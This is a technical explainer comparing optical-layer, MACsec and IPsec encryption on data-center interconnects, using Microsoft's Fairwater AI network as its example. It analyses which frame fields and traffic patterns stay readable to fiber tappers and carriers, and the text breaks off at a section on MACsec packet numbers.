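# Optical-layer, MACsec and IPsec encryption compared on data-center interconnects

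## What runs between AI data centers, and who could watch it?

A data-center interconnect is a high-capacity link between two data centers. It can span a few kilometers within one city or thousands of kilometers. Almost all interconnects run over optical fiber, which often passes through ducts, roadside huts and exchange buildings that belong to other companies, so operators have good reason to encrypt the traffic. They can do this in the optical transport frame that fills a wavelength of light, in each Ethernet frame with a standard called MACsec, or in each IP packet with a standard called IPsec. All three hide the content if run properly, but what they leave readable ranges from the addresses of the machines at either end to little more than the link's existence. Whatever an observer can learn from encrypted traffic without decrypting it is usually called metadata.

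Companies have begun training large AI models across several sites because it is hard to find enough land and electric power in one place. The links between those sites carry training data and the models themselves.

### The Fairwater network

Microsoft's Fairwater data centers are a convenient example because the company has described the network between them in some detail. One site is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and another is in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) away, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, a trade-press article written partly with AI help. Microsoft (2026) told investors on its January earnings call that it had connected the two sites, and Microsoft (2026) said in June that the first Wisconsin building was fully operational. The connection is a dedicated optical network that the company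 calls its AI WAN (wide-area network).

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* puts this network at 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some newly built and some acquired years earlier and repurposed. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports what looks like the same mileage as more than 120,000 "new fiber miles" delivered across the United States in a year, so the two accounts do not quite agree on how much is new. These figures may not be route lengths, because telecom companies usually count every strand in a cable separately. A single 144-strand cable running 700 miles would count as about 100,000 fiber miles. Microsoft's whole network grew by more than 25% in one year, which fits its reported total of over 500,000 miles.

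"Dedicated" fiber is used by one company, but that company may not own the cable or the ground it runs through. In an older post about its backbone, Microsoft wrote that it invests in private fiber, "sometimes called dark fiber", for its metropolitan, overland and undersea paths. A company can own such fiber or lease it long-term from a carrier. Leased fiber may share a cable with other customers' strands and be maintained by the same crew as the carrier's own fiber.

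The sites exchange data because their GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computation, train one model together. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that each GPU works on a slice of the training data, shares its results with all the others, and then updates the model at the same moment as they do, so one slow path delays them all. It is less clear how much of this exchange crosses between states. Microsoft describes "nearly real-time" training across sites, while Data Center Frontier reports that the tightest loops stay inside one rack or one site and that the AI WAN carries looser coordination, datasets and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training. Distance favors the looser arrangement, because light in glass travels about 200,000 km per second and takes at least 5.6 milliseconds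 to cover 1,130 km one way, whereas the chips otherwise wait microseconds. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum*, a report of a talk by Microsoft's Yawei Yin, adds that synchronous training jobs are highly sensitive to link failures and to jitter (irregular delay).

An outsider could learn that the sites exist and how large they are without watching the fiber. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates the site's power and computing capacity from satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, and lists OpenAI as a likely user. Watching the traffic might reveal details that photographs cannot, such as when a job starts or how often two sites exchange results.

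### One block of data, from Wisconsin to Atlanta

Suppose a server in Wisconsin sends a checkpoint to a server in Atlanta. The sending server cuts the file into pieces, typically of one to several thousand bytes, and puts an IP header in front of each. The header contains both servers' IP addresses, and routers along the way use the destination address to choose the next hop. The header and piece together are called an IP packet.

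The packet crosses each cable inside an Ethernet frame, which adds the hardware addresses (MAC addresses) of the ports at the two ends of that hop, and a checksum at the end. Each router removes the frame, reads the IP header and builds a new frame for the next hop. The IP addresses therefore normally stay the same for the whole journey, while the MAC addresses change at each router.

The last router in Wisconsin then sends the frame out of a port. High-speed Ethernet ports turn frames into 66-bit blocks, each with 64 bits of content and a two-bit label. A block contains either only frame data or some control information, such as a marker for the start or end of a frame, according to *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) from ITU-T, the United Nations body that standardizes telecommunications. Other control blocks fill the gaps between frames.

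A transponder packs this stream of blocks into frames of the optical transport network (OTN), which are fixed-length containers sent without gaps. Every OTN frame has a payload area for the customer's data and overhead fields for running the link. For line rates above 100 Gb/s, the container is a newer format called FlexO, and ITU-T allows Ethernet signals to go straight into it. The transponder also adds error-correcting bits so that the far end can repair damage from noise, then modulates the result onto laser light of a single wavelength, or color. A multiplexer combines many wavelengths onto one fiber, and amplifiers boost the light along the route. Equipment in Atlanta reverses these steps to deliver the receiving server's piece of the file.

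A coherent module in a router port can do the job of a separate transponder, so that the router itself launches the long-distance wavelength. In Lightwave's *Scaling for AI requires new ways of thinking* (2026), Tom Williams, who heads marketing at the optical supplier Acacia, cites a forecast of 100,000 of the 800 Gb/s modules a year from 2026 onward, but acknowledges that many customers still prefer separate transponders. The two options use closely related framing. ITU-T notes that the industry groups behind the common long-reach modules adopted a version of the FlexO frame.

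The encryption methods act at different points on this path, starting with IPsec. A server can apply IPsec, but between sites a gateway usually does. It encrypts the whole packet and puts a new IP header in front with the gateways' own addresses, which is called tunnel mode. MACsec acts at the Ethernet port, after the router has built the frame, and ends at the next port that holds the key. Optical encryption acts in the transponder or the coherent module. FlexOsec, the optional ITU-T standard for it, encrypts the payload area of the FlexO frame before the error-correcting bits are added, and covers one link between two pieces of OTN equipment.

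An encryption method can hide only what exists at the point where it encrypts. Every later step adds new fields around the encrypted data, and those stay readable unless another layer of encryption covers them. This is largely why the layers differ in what they hide.

### Dark fiber and leased wavelengths

Contracts vary, but a customer that leases dark fiber, which is fiber with no light in it, usually supplies its own optical equipment. Leasing a wavelength usually gives the customer a fixed-rate channel across a carrier's working optical system, and the customer plugs a router into the carrier's equipment at each end.

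| Equipment | Dark fiber | Leased wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| Routers and switches at the sites | Customer | Customer |
| Transponders or coherent modules for the long-distance signal | Customer | Carrier |
| Multiplexers that combine wavelengths | Customer | Carrier |
| Amplifiers and regenerators along the route | Customer, often in huts rented from the fiber's owner | Carrier |
| Cable and ducts | Fiber's owner | Carrier, or a company from which the carrier leases |

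A customer who leases a wavelength connects to the carrier through a short-reach port that carries Ethernet or OTN. ITU-T distinguishes these client interfaces, which are common hand-offs between companies, from the line interfaces used over long distances. The carrier generates the line signal, and if it turns on FlexOsec there, it also holds the keys, because ITU-T leaves key management to the network operator. A customer who wants protection from the carrier must encrypt before the hand-off.

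Carriers also sell connections that send a customer's traffic through the carrier's own Ethernet switches or IP routers, alongside other customers' traffic. These connections are more flexible than a wavelength, but they let more of the carrier's equipment read headers. AI sites may be moving in the opposite direction. Williams reports an estimate that links between AI clusters need eight times the bandwidth of ordinary cloud interconnects, and says some operators are considering adding capacity several fibers at a time instead of by the wavelength.

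### AES-GCM, and why some fields stay readable

All three layers can use the same cipher mode, AES-GCM, which Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specified for NIST, the US standards institute. AES by itself encrypts one block of 128 bits under a secret key K. GCM extends it to longer messages by encrypting a counter and using the output as a mask. The sender takes a number that it has never used with this key before, called a nonce or initialization vector, attaches a counter to it and runs AES on the result. Raising the counter by one gives the next 128 bits of mask. With the usual 96-bit nonce N, the i-th block of plaintext P becomes the i-th block of ciphertext C as follows, where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive-or):

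C(i) = P(i) ⊕ AES(K, N followed by i + 1)

The receiver makes the same mask and removes it. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so the cipher does not hide length from an observer. An observer can also see the packet number that many protocols send in the clear so that the receiver can work out the nonce. Repeating a nonce is a serious fault because the two masks are then identical, and combining the two ciphertexts cancels the masks and leaves the two plaintexts combined with each other. According to NIST, GCM's security depends strongly on never repeating a nonce, and also on the length of the authentication tag.

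The tag protects against tampering. It is a short check value that only a holder of the key can compute, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag does not match. GCM treats the message blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a secret point that depends on the key, and then masks the result with AES. Current rules permit some tags shorter than 96 bits, but NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announces that the coming revision will drop them.

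The tag covers more than the ciphertext. McGrew (2008), in *Authenticated Encryption*, set out a general interface for ciphers of this type. As McGrew later restated it, the sender supplies a key, a plaintext, a nonce and "associated data", which the cipher authenticates but does not encrypt. This data typically includes addresses, sequence numbers and version numbers. Some fields must stay readable because a switch without the key needs the address to forward a frame, and the receiver needs to identify the right key before it can decrypt anything. An attacker can therefore read the associated data but cannot change it undetected. FlexOsec treats its basic overhead fields the same way.

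### Addressing, framing, timing and volume

Two of the four kinds of metadata on an interconnect are addressing and framing. Addressing identifies which machines or sites are communicating. If an IP header has one address in Wisconsin and one in Atlanta, an observer can identify both sites even if the rest of the packet is unreadable. Framing marks where each message begins and ends, which also reveals its length. An observer who can see frame boundaries can tell a 64-byte acknowledgment from a 4,000-byte piece of a file.

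Timing is the pattern of activity over time, such as a burst every 30 seconds. Volume is the total amount of data sent. A 400 Gb/s link running full for 200 seconds moves about 10 terabytes, and an observer who expects a checkpoint of that size may infer that one was sent. Timing and volume can leak even when no addresses or frame boundaries are visible, if the observer can tell data from filler.

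That proviso depends on the fact that a fast Ethernet link transmits continuously. When a port has no frame to send, it sends idle characters, which the receiver discards. ITU-T describes how equipment inserts or removes these characters to match the flow of packets to the fixed rate of the line, in whole blocks where the link uses 66-bit coding. A link at a tenth of its capacity sends mostly idle blocks, and its light is as steady as that of a full link, so an instrument that measures only optical power cannot distinguish the two.

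An observer who recovers the blocks can count them. The links scramble their bits, but only to avoid long runs of ones or zeros that would disrupt the receiver's clock. The scrambling pattern is public and has no key, so anyone can undo it.

How well encryption hides a link's activity depends on whether it covers the idle characters. MACsec encrypts frames and IPsec encrypts packets, but when there is nothing to send, the port transmits ordinary idle blocks that an observer can recognize. Encryption of the OTN payload area covers everything in it, including filler. OTN uses filler throughout. One common method of carrying Ethernet keeps the idle blocks and adjusts their number, while another inserts its own idle frames between the customer's frames. Once encrypted, both kinds of filler look like data, so an observer cannot distinguish quiet periods from busy ones.

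Operators can also hide traffic patterns at higher network layers by adding padding or dummy packets. IPsec has an option for this. But according to *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, which specifies IPsec's packet format, the option generally works only if the encryption also conceals the ultimate source and destination, as tunnel mode between gateways does, and if enough traffic flows between the two ends.

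### The observers

Someone can tap a fiber at a manhole or in a hut by bending it slightly and collecting the light that leaks out. This light includes every wavelength in that strand. To recover the bits, the tapper needs a receiver about as good as the one at the far end and has to know the signal format. Published standards describe the format for some equipment, while manufacturers keep it secret for other equipment. The tapper can then read whatever the outermost layer of encryption does not cover.

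Some of the carrier's optical equipment (amplifiers, filters and power monitors) handles light, while transponders, OTN switches and regenerators handle bits. ITU-T notes that an optical monitor works on the wave, not on the client's information, and that the wave might carry no client information at all. A regenerator converts a degraded signal back into digital form, corrects its timing and retransmits it, so whoever controls one has access to the bit stream without needing a tap.

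The number of such places on a route depends on the optics. ITU-T's long-reach FlexO formats aim for up to 450 km, and at that reach the path from Wisconsin to Atlanta would need at least two regenerators. Other equipment passed 1,000 km around 2000, so Microsoft may need fewer or none. Data Center Frontier reports that the AI WAN keeps conversions between light and electronics to a minimum. Microsoft does this to reduce delay, but it also leaves fewer places where equipment along the route holds the bits.

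A carrier's Ethernet switch handles the traffic only if the customer buys a switched service. To forward a frame, the switch must find its boundaries and read its destination MAC address, so the customer cannot encrypt either. An IP router removes the Ethernet frame and forwards by the IP header, so that header must be readable too, even if it is only the outer header of an IPsec tunnel. Both devices can also log what they forward, with times and byte counts. Most carriers already collect such records to run their networks and bill customers, so a carrier may be able to watch a customer's traffic just by keeping the logs.

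## What does encryption at the optical layer hide, and what stays readable?

Optical encryption hides more than encryption at the higher layers because it is the last step before traffic leaves a site and covers the IP packets, the Ethernet frames and the idle characters between them. An observer on the fiber cannot read MAC or IP addresses, find where one Ethernet frame ends and the next begins, or tell a busy link from an idle one. The transport network's overhead fields stay readable. They make up less than half a percent of the bits, but they can identify the ends of a circuit and show how much capacity the operator has assigned to it. How much they reveal depends on which part of the transport frame the equipment encrypts.

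### The OTN frame

ITU-T defines the OTN frame as a grid of 4 rows with 4,080 bytes in each. Equipment sends the first row from left to right, then the other three, and starts the next frame immediately. The grid is the same size at every speed, so a faster link simply sends it in less time. For the 111.81 Gb/s line signal that carries 100 Gb/s Ethernet, the frame period is:

T = (4 × 4,080 × 8 bits) ÷ 111.81 Gb/s = 1.168 microseconds

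That is about 856,000 frames per second. The version for 10 Gb/s signals takes 12.19 microseconds per frame.

The last 256 columns can hold error-correcting bytes. The first 16 columns hold the overhead, which comes to 64 bytes, or 0.39% of the frame. The remaining 15,232 bytes are payload. The overhead has four parts, and they do not all travel the same distance:

| Part of the overhead | Bytes | Main purpose | Where equipment replaces or removes it |
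|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 7 | Marks the start of the frame and counts frames | Wherever the signal changes between light and electronics |
| OTU (optical transport unit) | 7 | Monitors one section of the route | Same as alignment |
| ODU (optical data unit) | 42 | Monitors and manages the whole path, and up to six segments of it | Mostly at the ends of the path |
| OPU (optical payload unit) | 8 | Describes the payload and how it fits into the frame | Where the client signal leaves OTN |

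A payload can contain one client signal or several slower OTN signals. To carry several, the equipment divides the payload area into tributary slots, which are sets of regularly spaced bytes, and assigns each slot to one of the signals. Each slower signal keeps its own ODU and OPU overhead, so one frame can contain overhead at more than one level.

### The FlexO frame

Above 100 Gb/s, the outermost frame is the FlexO frame. TTC's *Flexible OTN common elements* (2025), the Japanese edition of the ITU standard, specifies 128 rows of 5,140 bits, or 657,920 bits per frame. The first 1,280 bits are overhead: 480 for alignment, 480 for "extended" overhead with fields for particular uses such as encryption, and 320 for "basic" overhead. Overhead makes up 0.19% of the frame, about half its share of an OTN frame.

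Each FlexO frame belongs to a stream of roughly 100 Gb/s called an instance. A 400 Gb/s signal interleaves four instances, and an 800 Gb/s signal interleaves eight. The frame period is 6.539 microseconds in the version designed for Ethernet and 6.228 microseconds in the slightly faster version designed for OTN signals. Some basic fields need more than 320 bits, so the equipment spreads them over eight frames.

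A FlexO payload can contain either OTN frames or Ethernet. About five OTN frames fit into each FlexO frame, and their overhead lies inside the payload area. If the transponder puts Ethernet straight into FlexO, there is no OTN path overhead. ITU-T added this option for point-to-point Ethernet services, and it suits a dedicated link between two data centers.

### Encrypting only the OTN payload

One form of OTN encryption, which suppliers often call OTNsec, encrypts the 15,232 payload bytes of each frame and leaves all 64 overhead bytes readable. Adva Network Security's *Can you afford to operate your optical network without Layer 1 encryption* (2024) describes it as protecting the complete payload, whatever protocol the customer uses. One encryptor can therefore protect the combined traffic of several different interfaces.

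The main advantage of this design is that encryption can cover a whole route. *A protocol for Optical Data Unit service encryption* (2015), a paper listed on Nokia's website, proposed encrypting at the point where Ethernet enters the ODU, because the ODU travels from end to end regardless of the sections in between. *Key synchronization for end-to-end ODU service encryption*, a related paper, adds that an ODU path can cross boundaries between operators. Because the overhead stays readable, switches and regenerators on the way can read and update the parts they need and pass on the encrypted payload without holding a key.

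When several circuits share a frame, the operator can encrypt the outer payload or each inner circuit separately. Encrypting the outer payload also hides the inner circuits' overhead, but a switch then has to decrypt the payload before it can reroute one of those circuits. Encrypting each circuit separately avoids that decryption and leaves every circuit's overhead readable.

The two ends also need to send each other encryption data, such as authentication tags and signals that a key is about to change, but the original OTN frame has no fields for it. The paper on key synchronization warns that products might use reserved overhead bytes and then fail to work with other makers' equipment. ITU-T forbids operators and vendors to use those bytes for proprietary purposes, but provides separate experimental bytes. A payload-only product may therefore add readable fields of its own, which an observer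 could interpret only by knowing the product.

ITU-T's guidance on the choice of layer, *Optical transport network security* (Supplement 76, 2021), surveys uses for secure transport at various OTN layers. It had the support of Ciena, Cisco, Huawei and other equipment and chip companies. The subject was still open four years later, when Nokia's *B1T OTN applications* (2025) raised secure transport at the path layer for future OTN signals beyond 1 Tb/s. Altera's *100 Gbit/s AES-GCM OTNsec FlexOsec Product Brief* (2026) advertises one encryption design for programmable chips that works with both OTNsec and FlexOsec.

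### FlexOsec

ITU-T (2020) added FlexOsec to the FlexO standard in an amendment. FlexOsec encrypts each instance separately, using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It encrypts the entire payload area, 656,640 bits per frame, so it also hides the overhead of any OTN frames in the payload.

The FlexO overhead stays readable, but the authentication tag protects some of it against tampering. ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024) sets out the coverage, and the Japanese edition gives the exact boundary:

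| Part of the FlexO frame | Bits | Encrypted | Authenticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 480 | No | No |
| Extended overhead | 480 | No | Last 192 bits only |
| Basic overhead | 320 | No | Yes |
| Payload area | 656,640 | Yes | Yes |

The boundary falls partway through the extended overhead because of regenerators. The first 288 bits include the regenerators' status field and message channel, as well as the tag itself. A regenerator has to write new values into its fields before sending the frame on, so if the tag covered them, the check at the far end would fail every time. Leaving them out allows a regenerator to pass on the encrypted payload without a key, but someone with control of the line could then change a regenerator's status report or messages without FlexOsec detecting it.

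The tag also doesn't protect the contents of the key-exchange channel, even though the channel is inside the authenticated part. TTC specifies that the sender calculates the tag as though this channel contained only zeros, then inserts the real contents. Any protocol that uses the channel to agree on keys therefore needs its own protection against tampering.

The authentication tag for one frame travels in the extended overhead of the next. To block altered data, a receiver must hold each frame until its tag arrives, but the standard makes this buffering optional. When a check fails, the receiver can replace the authenticated part of the frame with a fixed pattern.

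FlexOsec builds the 96-bit nonce from a user-set 32-bit identifier and a 64-bit frame number. The frame number rises by one with every frame and returns to zero when the key changes. At 6.539 microseconds per frame, the counter would take almost four million years to run out. A nonce could still repeat if equipment reset the counter without changing the key, or if two instances used the same key and identifier.

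The frame number is readable, so an observer can multiply it by the frame period to find how long ago the key last changed. A frame number of 550 million means the key changed about an hour ago. Nearby fields show whether FlexOsec is on and which of four possible keys comes next. These details might reveal an operator's maintenance habits, but nothing about the customer's data.

ITU-T leaves key management to operators, so FlexOsec provides only a two-bit key index, which lets both ends change keys at the same frame, and an optional channel of one byte per frame for key-exchange messages. TTC notes that the protocol in that channel may be specific to a vendor, operator or user. The earlier paper on key synchronization identified OTN's lack of a standard key-exchange method as a problem. FlexOsec does not define one either, so equipment from two manufacturers could follow the standard exactly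 and still be unable to agree on a key.

### Identifiers, slots and management messages

The most revealing readable field is probably the trail trace identifier, a 64-byte text that identifies the source and destination of a connection and includes other information the operator chooses. The equipment at the far end compares it with the text it expects and raises an alarm if someone has connected the wrong circuits. Each frame carries one byte of the text, so an observer can collect all of it from a 100 Gb/s OTN link in 75 microseconds.

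An OTN frame has room for eight such identifiers: one for the section, one for the whole path and one for each of the six monitored segments. They identify points in the transport network rather than servers, so they reveal less than IP addresses do. But an operator may use the free text for a site name, a circuit number or a customer's name.

Payload-only encryption leaves all eight identifiers readable. FlexOsec hides those inside its payload but leaves one identifier for the regenerator section in its own overhead, if the operator uses it. On a route through several OTN switches, that identifier covers only part of the route. On a direct link between two data centers, the section may have the same endpoints as the whole path, so FlexOsec may not hide them.

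The payload type is a code for what the frame contains. In FlexO, one value means Ethernet, others mean OTN frames, and another marks a test pattern. An observer could use the test-pattern value to spot a new link being tested before it carries customer traffic. Both designs leave the payload type of their own frame readable, but FlexOsec hides the payload types of any OTN frames inside.

Slot occupancy is more informative on a shared OTN link. A 100 Gb/s OTN payload has 80 tributary slots of about 1.25 Gb/s each, and the overhead shows which signal occupies each slot and which slots are empty. This information repeats every 256 frames, or about every 0.3 milliseconds. The number of slots a signal occupies can also suggest the type of client. In ITU-T's example, a 25 Gb/s Ethernet signal needs 21 slots.

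FlexOsec hides this fine division but leaves a coarser one readable. The basic overhead shows which instances belong to the same group and whether each contains a client, so an observer can measure assigned capacity only in steps of 100 Gb/s. The overhead also has a bit that the transponder sets when the signal from the customer's router fails, so an observer can tell when the router's port has gone down.

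Protection-switching fields coordinate a move to a backup path, so an observer who reads them can learn that a backup exists and when the operator uses it. To measure delay, one end changes a bit in the delay-measurement field and the other end sends the change back. Someone tapping both directions near one end can time the round trip. If it takes 11.2 milliseconds, the far end is about 1,120 km of fiber away. Payload-only encryption leaves both fields readable, but FlexOsec hides them because they exist only in the OTN frames inside FlexOsec's payload.

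The management channels may be a larger problem because they carry whatever operators send through them. OTN has one general channel for each section and two for each path. FlexO has a channel of about 18 Mb/s on each interface and another of about 10 Mb/s for regenerators. The FlexO standard does not fix the format or content of either. Neither optical design encrypts the channels in its own overhead, so their secrecy depends on the management software.

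That software may protect some messages better than others. In a security policy for its Waveserver Ai management card, the US equipment maker Ciena lists encrypted management sessions but claims no security for alerts and alarms sent by SNMP, a common protocol for reporting equipment status. An operator may send those messages over a separate network. If they go through the overhead channels instead, someone tapping the fiber may be able to read them, and any traffic counters among them could reveal the traffic load that encrypting the payload hides.

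| Field | Payload-only OTN encryption | FlexOsec |
|---|---|---|
| Source and destination identifiers | Readable for the section, path and monitored segments | Readable for the regenerator section; hidden in the OTN frames inside |
| Payload type | Readable | Readable for the FlexO frame; hidden in the OTN frames inside |
| Slot occupancy | Readable, in slots of about 1.25 or 5 Gb/s | Readable only in steps of 100 Gb/s |
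| Protection switching | Readable | Hidden |
| Delay measurement | Readable | Hidden |
| Management channels | Readable unless the management software encrypts them | FlexO channels readable unless the management software encrypts them; OTN channels hidden |
| Faults and maintenance | Readable | Readable for the FlexO link and its direct client |

In the table, payload-only encryption applies to the outermost OTN frame. If that frame travels inside FlexO without FlexOsec, an observer can read the FlexO overhead as well.

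### The supervisory channel

Optical systems often also carry readable information in the optical supervisory channel, which uses a separate wavelength. Amplifiers and filters handle light without touching the frames, so they cannot add overhead to the signals passing through them. ITU-T therefore specifies that their management information be sent alongside those signals. This information includes which wavelengths should be present in each part of the route, and an operator can use it to find faults and wrong connections.

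Neither payload-only encryption nor FlexOsec covers the supervisory channel, because both work inside the frames on the data wavelengths. Encrypting the whole channel end to end would prevent amplifier sites from reading the part they need. Each site separates the supervisory wavelength from the others, extracts the information for the span that has just ended, writes new information for the next span and sends the channel on.

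A manufacturer could still encrypt the supervisory channel between neighboring sites. ITU-T standardizes what information the channel contains but not its frame format or wavelength, so whether it is encrypted depends on the product. Someone who can read the channel may learn the planned set of wavelengths and their alarms, but the OTN fields don't reveal packet addresses or traffic volumes. Links that carry a single client signal generally have no supervisory channel, and neither do small networks made only of passive optical parts.

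### Why load disappears

A transponder that maps Ethernet into FlexO receives 66-bit Ethernet blocks at a constant rate, including idle blocks. It combines every four into one 257-bit block, places these larger blocks in the FlexO payload area and encrypts the whole payload area. Customer frames have no fixed alignment with FlexO frames, so the start of a FlexO frame does not indicate the start of a packet.

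Suppose a 400 Gb/s Ethernet link is 5% full at noon and 95% full at one o'clock. At both times, the transponder sends about 153,000 FlexO frames per second in each of four instances, and each frame has 656,640 encrypted bits. AES-GCM makes the idle blocks look as random as the busy ones. An observer therefore cannot infer the load from the number or length of the frames.

One readable field counts how much of the payload area the client signal fills, but it does not reveal how busy the link is. The transponder needs this count because its clock and the router's clock never run at exactly the same speed. In every group of four FlexO frames, the payload area has 10,220 positions for client blocks. According to TTC's figures for 400 Gb/s Ethernet, the average number in use is 10,215.9, with a range of about 1.2 in either direction. The transponder fills the rest with zeros before encryption.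 Idle blocks count as client data, so the number depends on the speed of the router's clock and not on the amount of traffic. It might help an observer recognize a particular clock.

Payload-only OTN encryption also hides the traffic load, because the filler is again inside the encrypted payload. This works only while the circuit's size stays fixed.

### Changes an observer can still see

OTN can resize some packet circuits without interrupting them by changing the number of tributary slots each circuit uses, which ITU-T calls hitless adjustment. If an operator resizes a circuit to follow demand, anyone who can read the slot list can watch demand rise and fall in steps of about 1.25 Gb/s. Payload-only encryption leaves a frame's own slot list readable, whereas FlexOsec encrypts it.

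This leak probably matters little for the largest AI interconnects. The resizing method applies to packets in a particular OTN wrapper used mainly below 100 Gb/s. A 400 or 800 Gb/s Ethernet signal mapped directly into FlexO has a fixed rate and no slots to resize. The risk is greater for a smaller circuit on a shared OTN network, such as a link to an office or a backup site.

Encrypting the bits cannot hide the wavelengths that carry them. Each signal occupies a range of optical frequencies with a particular center and width. An observer with a spectrum analyzer can count the signals and measure their power without decoding them or knowing their format. The width roughly indicates the symbol rate, which limits how much data the wavelength can carry.

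If an operator turns on ten new 800 Gb/s wavelengths, an observer may notice roughly 8 Tb/s of new capacity. Operators usually leave working wavelengths on, so such changes are more likely to follow construction and repairs than hourly demand. Some systems fill unused parts of the spectrum with noise to keep the amplifiers stable, which makes a new signal harder to spot. An operator that switched wavelengths off to save power whenever demand fell would reveal much of the variation in traffic that constant-rate framing hides.

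### Where the encryption ends

FlexOsec covers one link at a time, and ITU-T describes its use between pieces of equipment that belong to the same operator. An OTN switch at the end of the link has to decrypt the payload before it can read the OTN overhead and direct each circuit to the right output. It can then encrypt the traffic again for the next link, but everything FlexOsec protected is briefly exposed inside the switch, and a carrier that owns the switch can read whatever the customer has not already encrypted.

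ITU-T's documents differ slightly on regenerators. Its OTN overview lists them among the equipment at the ends of secured links, while its shorter FlexO guide says a regenerator can process its own overhead and leave the payload untouched. The frame format supports the second arrangement, so an operator can apparently choose whether a regenerator holds a key. If the Wisconsin–Atlanta route used two FlexO regenerators, this choice would determine whether two more sites could access the decrypted traffic.

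Payload-only encryption avoids this problem by running from one end of the OTN path to the other, but it exposes more overhead on every fiber in between. An operator could in principle combine the two designs. Someone tapping a fiber would then see only the FlexO overhead, while a switch on the route could read the OTN overhead but not the customer's payload. Both sites would have to manage two sets of keys.

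### "All traffic" in a vendor's security policy

Optical encryption does not cover everything on the fiber, though equipment makers sometimes describe it as if it did. Ciena's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy WaveLogic 5 Extreme Encryption Modem* (2024) is a useful check on those descriptions. The modem is a card that fits inside a Ciena transponder. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and the United States and Canada jointly run the program that validates products against it.

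In the overview, Ciena states that AES-GCM encrypts "All traffic entering and exiting the module via the optical connector". The technical description is narrower, stating that the encryption block works on "client payload data". There, Ciena also lists the module's ports, with AES-GCM for the client payload and TLS 1.3 for control and status messages on the optical port.

These statements agree if "all traffic" means the customer's data and the modem's own messages, but they do not show that the framing overhead is unreadable. The receiving modem has to find the start of a frame before it can decrypt anything, so at least some alignment information must stay unencrypted. Ciena does not list the overhead fields in its description of the encrypted data, and the policy does not give enough detail to tell how many of them an observer could read.

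FlexOsec's field list cannot fill that gap, because the modem may not follow FlexOsec. Ciena reports that the modem generates its nonces with an internal random number generator, whereas FlexOsec builds them from a fixed identifier and a frame counter. A validated product can therefore differ from the standard in what it leaves visible on the line.

The FIPS validation covers matters such as approved algorithms, key handling and physical protection against tampering. Ciena's policy lists Level 2 overall, the second of four levels, and marks the category for mitigating other attacks as not applicable. The validation is good reason to trust the payload encryption, but it does not cover metadata or resistance to traffic analysis.

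The same list of ports shows that the customer's data is still plaintext on the client side, between the modem and the rest of the transponder. The cable from the router to the transponder is also unprotected unless the router encrypts the traffic first.

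## What does MACsec hide, and what stays readable?

MACsec can protect the cable between the router and the transponder as well as the fiber beyond it, because the router's port encrypts each Ethernet frame before sending it. This hides the whole IP packet, including the IP addresses. But MACsec encrypts each frame separately, so an observer who recovers the bits can still see the source and destination MAC addresses, the length of every frame and the idle characters between frames. Each frame also carries a readable tag with a running count of frames, so an observer who looks only occasionally can work out how many passed in between.

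### The MACsec frame

An Ethernet frame starts with its MAC addresses, followed by an optional VLAN tag (a label that divides one physical network into several virtual ones), an EtherType code for the kind of packet inside, and the packet itself. MACsec leaves the addresses unencrypted and inserts its security tag after them. It then encrypts everything from the VLAN tag to the end of the packet and adds an integrity value, the AES-GCM authentication tag.

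| Field | Bytes | Readable or hidden | What an observer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination MAC address | 6 | Readable | The receiving port |
| Source MAC address | 6 | Readable | The sending port |
| Security tag: MACsec EtherType | 2 | Readable | That the link uses MACsec |
| Security tag: flags and key number | 1 | Readable | Whether the data is encrypted, and which of four keys is in use |
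| Security tag: short length | 1 | Readable | The exact length of the data if it is under 48 bytes; otherwise zero |
| Security tag: packet number | 4 | Readable | How many frames the sender has protected with this key |
| Security tag: channel identifier (optional) | 8 | Readable | The sending device and port |
| Encrypted data: VLAN tag, original EtherType and packet | Same as the original | Hidden | Only its length |
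| Integrity value | 16 | Readable, but looks random | Nothing |
| Checksum | 4 | Readable | Nothing more |

A 1,500-byte IP packet without a VLAN tag becomes a 1,550-byte MACsec frame if the sender includes the channel identifier. MACsec encrypts the packet and its EtherType, which total 1,502 bytes.

Seaman, the editor of the MACsec standard, explains in the presentation *MAC Data Security* (2026) that the integrity check covers the security tag and the source and destination addresses, because the addresses affect how switches forward this frame and later ones.

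Two of the flags show whether the sender encrypted the data or only authenticated it. The documentation for Protocol++, a network protocol library, says one reason to only authenticate is that network-management tools can then read the traffic without the key. Anyone else who intercepts the traffic can read it too. *MACsec Test Vectors* (Seaman, 2011) prints several frames that are only authenticated, byte by byte, and their IP data is unencrypted. If an operator turns on MACsec but leaves it in authentication-only mode by mistake, an observer can spot the error from a single frame.

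The test vectors also show that the short-length field and the channel identifier add little to what an observer already knows. When a frame has 42 bytes of data, the short-length field contains 42, but anyone who can see the frame's boundaries can count the bytes. The channel identifier combines a device number, usually a MAC address, with a port number. When the sender omits it, the receiver rebuilds it from the frame's source address and port number 1, and an observer can do the same.

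### Frame length and idle characters

Since AES-GCM preserves length and MACsec adds a fixed number of bytes, an observer can subtract them to find the original frame's exact length.

The idle characters are readable because the port adds them after encryption. In 800 Gb/s Ethernet, according to the chip-component designer Cadence, the MACsec block passes its packets to a later stage, which inserts the characters between frames and converts everything to the line format. At that speed, each 66-bit block takes 80 picoseconds, so someone with a suitable receiver can time the start and end of a frame very precisely.

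If the 400 Gb/s link from the previous section used only MACsec, idle blocks would fill about 95% of the signal at noon and 5% at one o'clock. An observer could measure the load over any interval by counting these blocks.

MACsec's designers knew about this exposure. *MAC Privacy protection* (2020), a draft from the IEEE 802.1 working group responsible for the standard, explains that MACsec deliberately sends each frame with minimal delay and adds only the bytes needed for encryption and authentication. It also acknowledges that an observer may be able to match frame sizes and timing to particular applications, and might gain important information just from the amount of data sent.

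### The packet number

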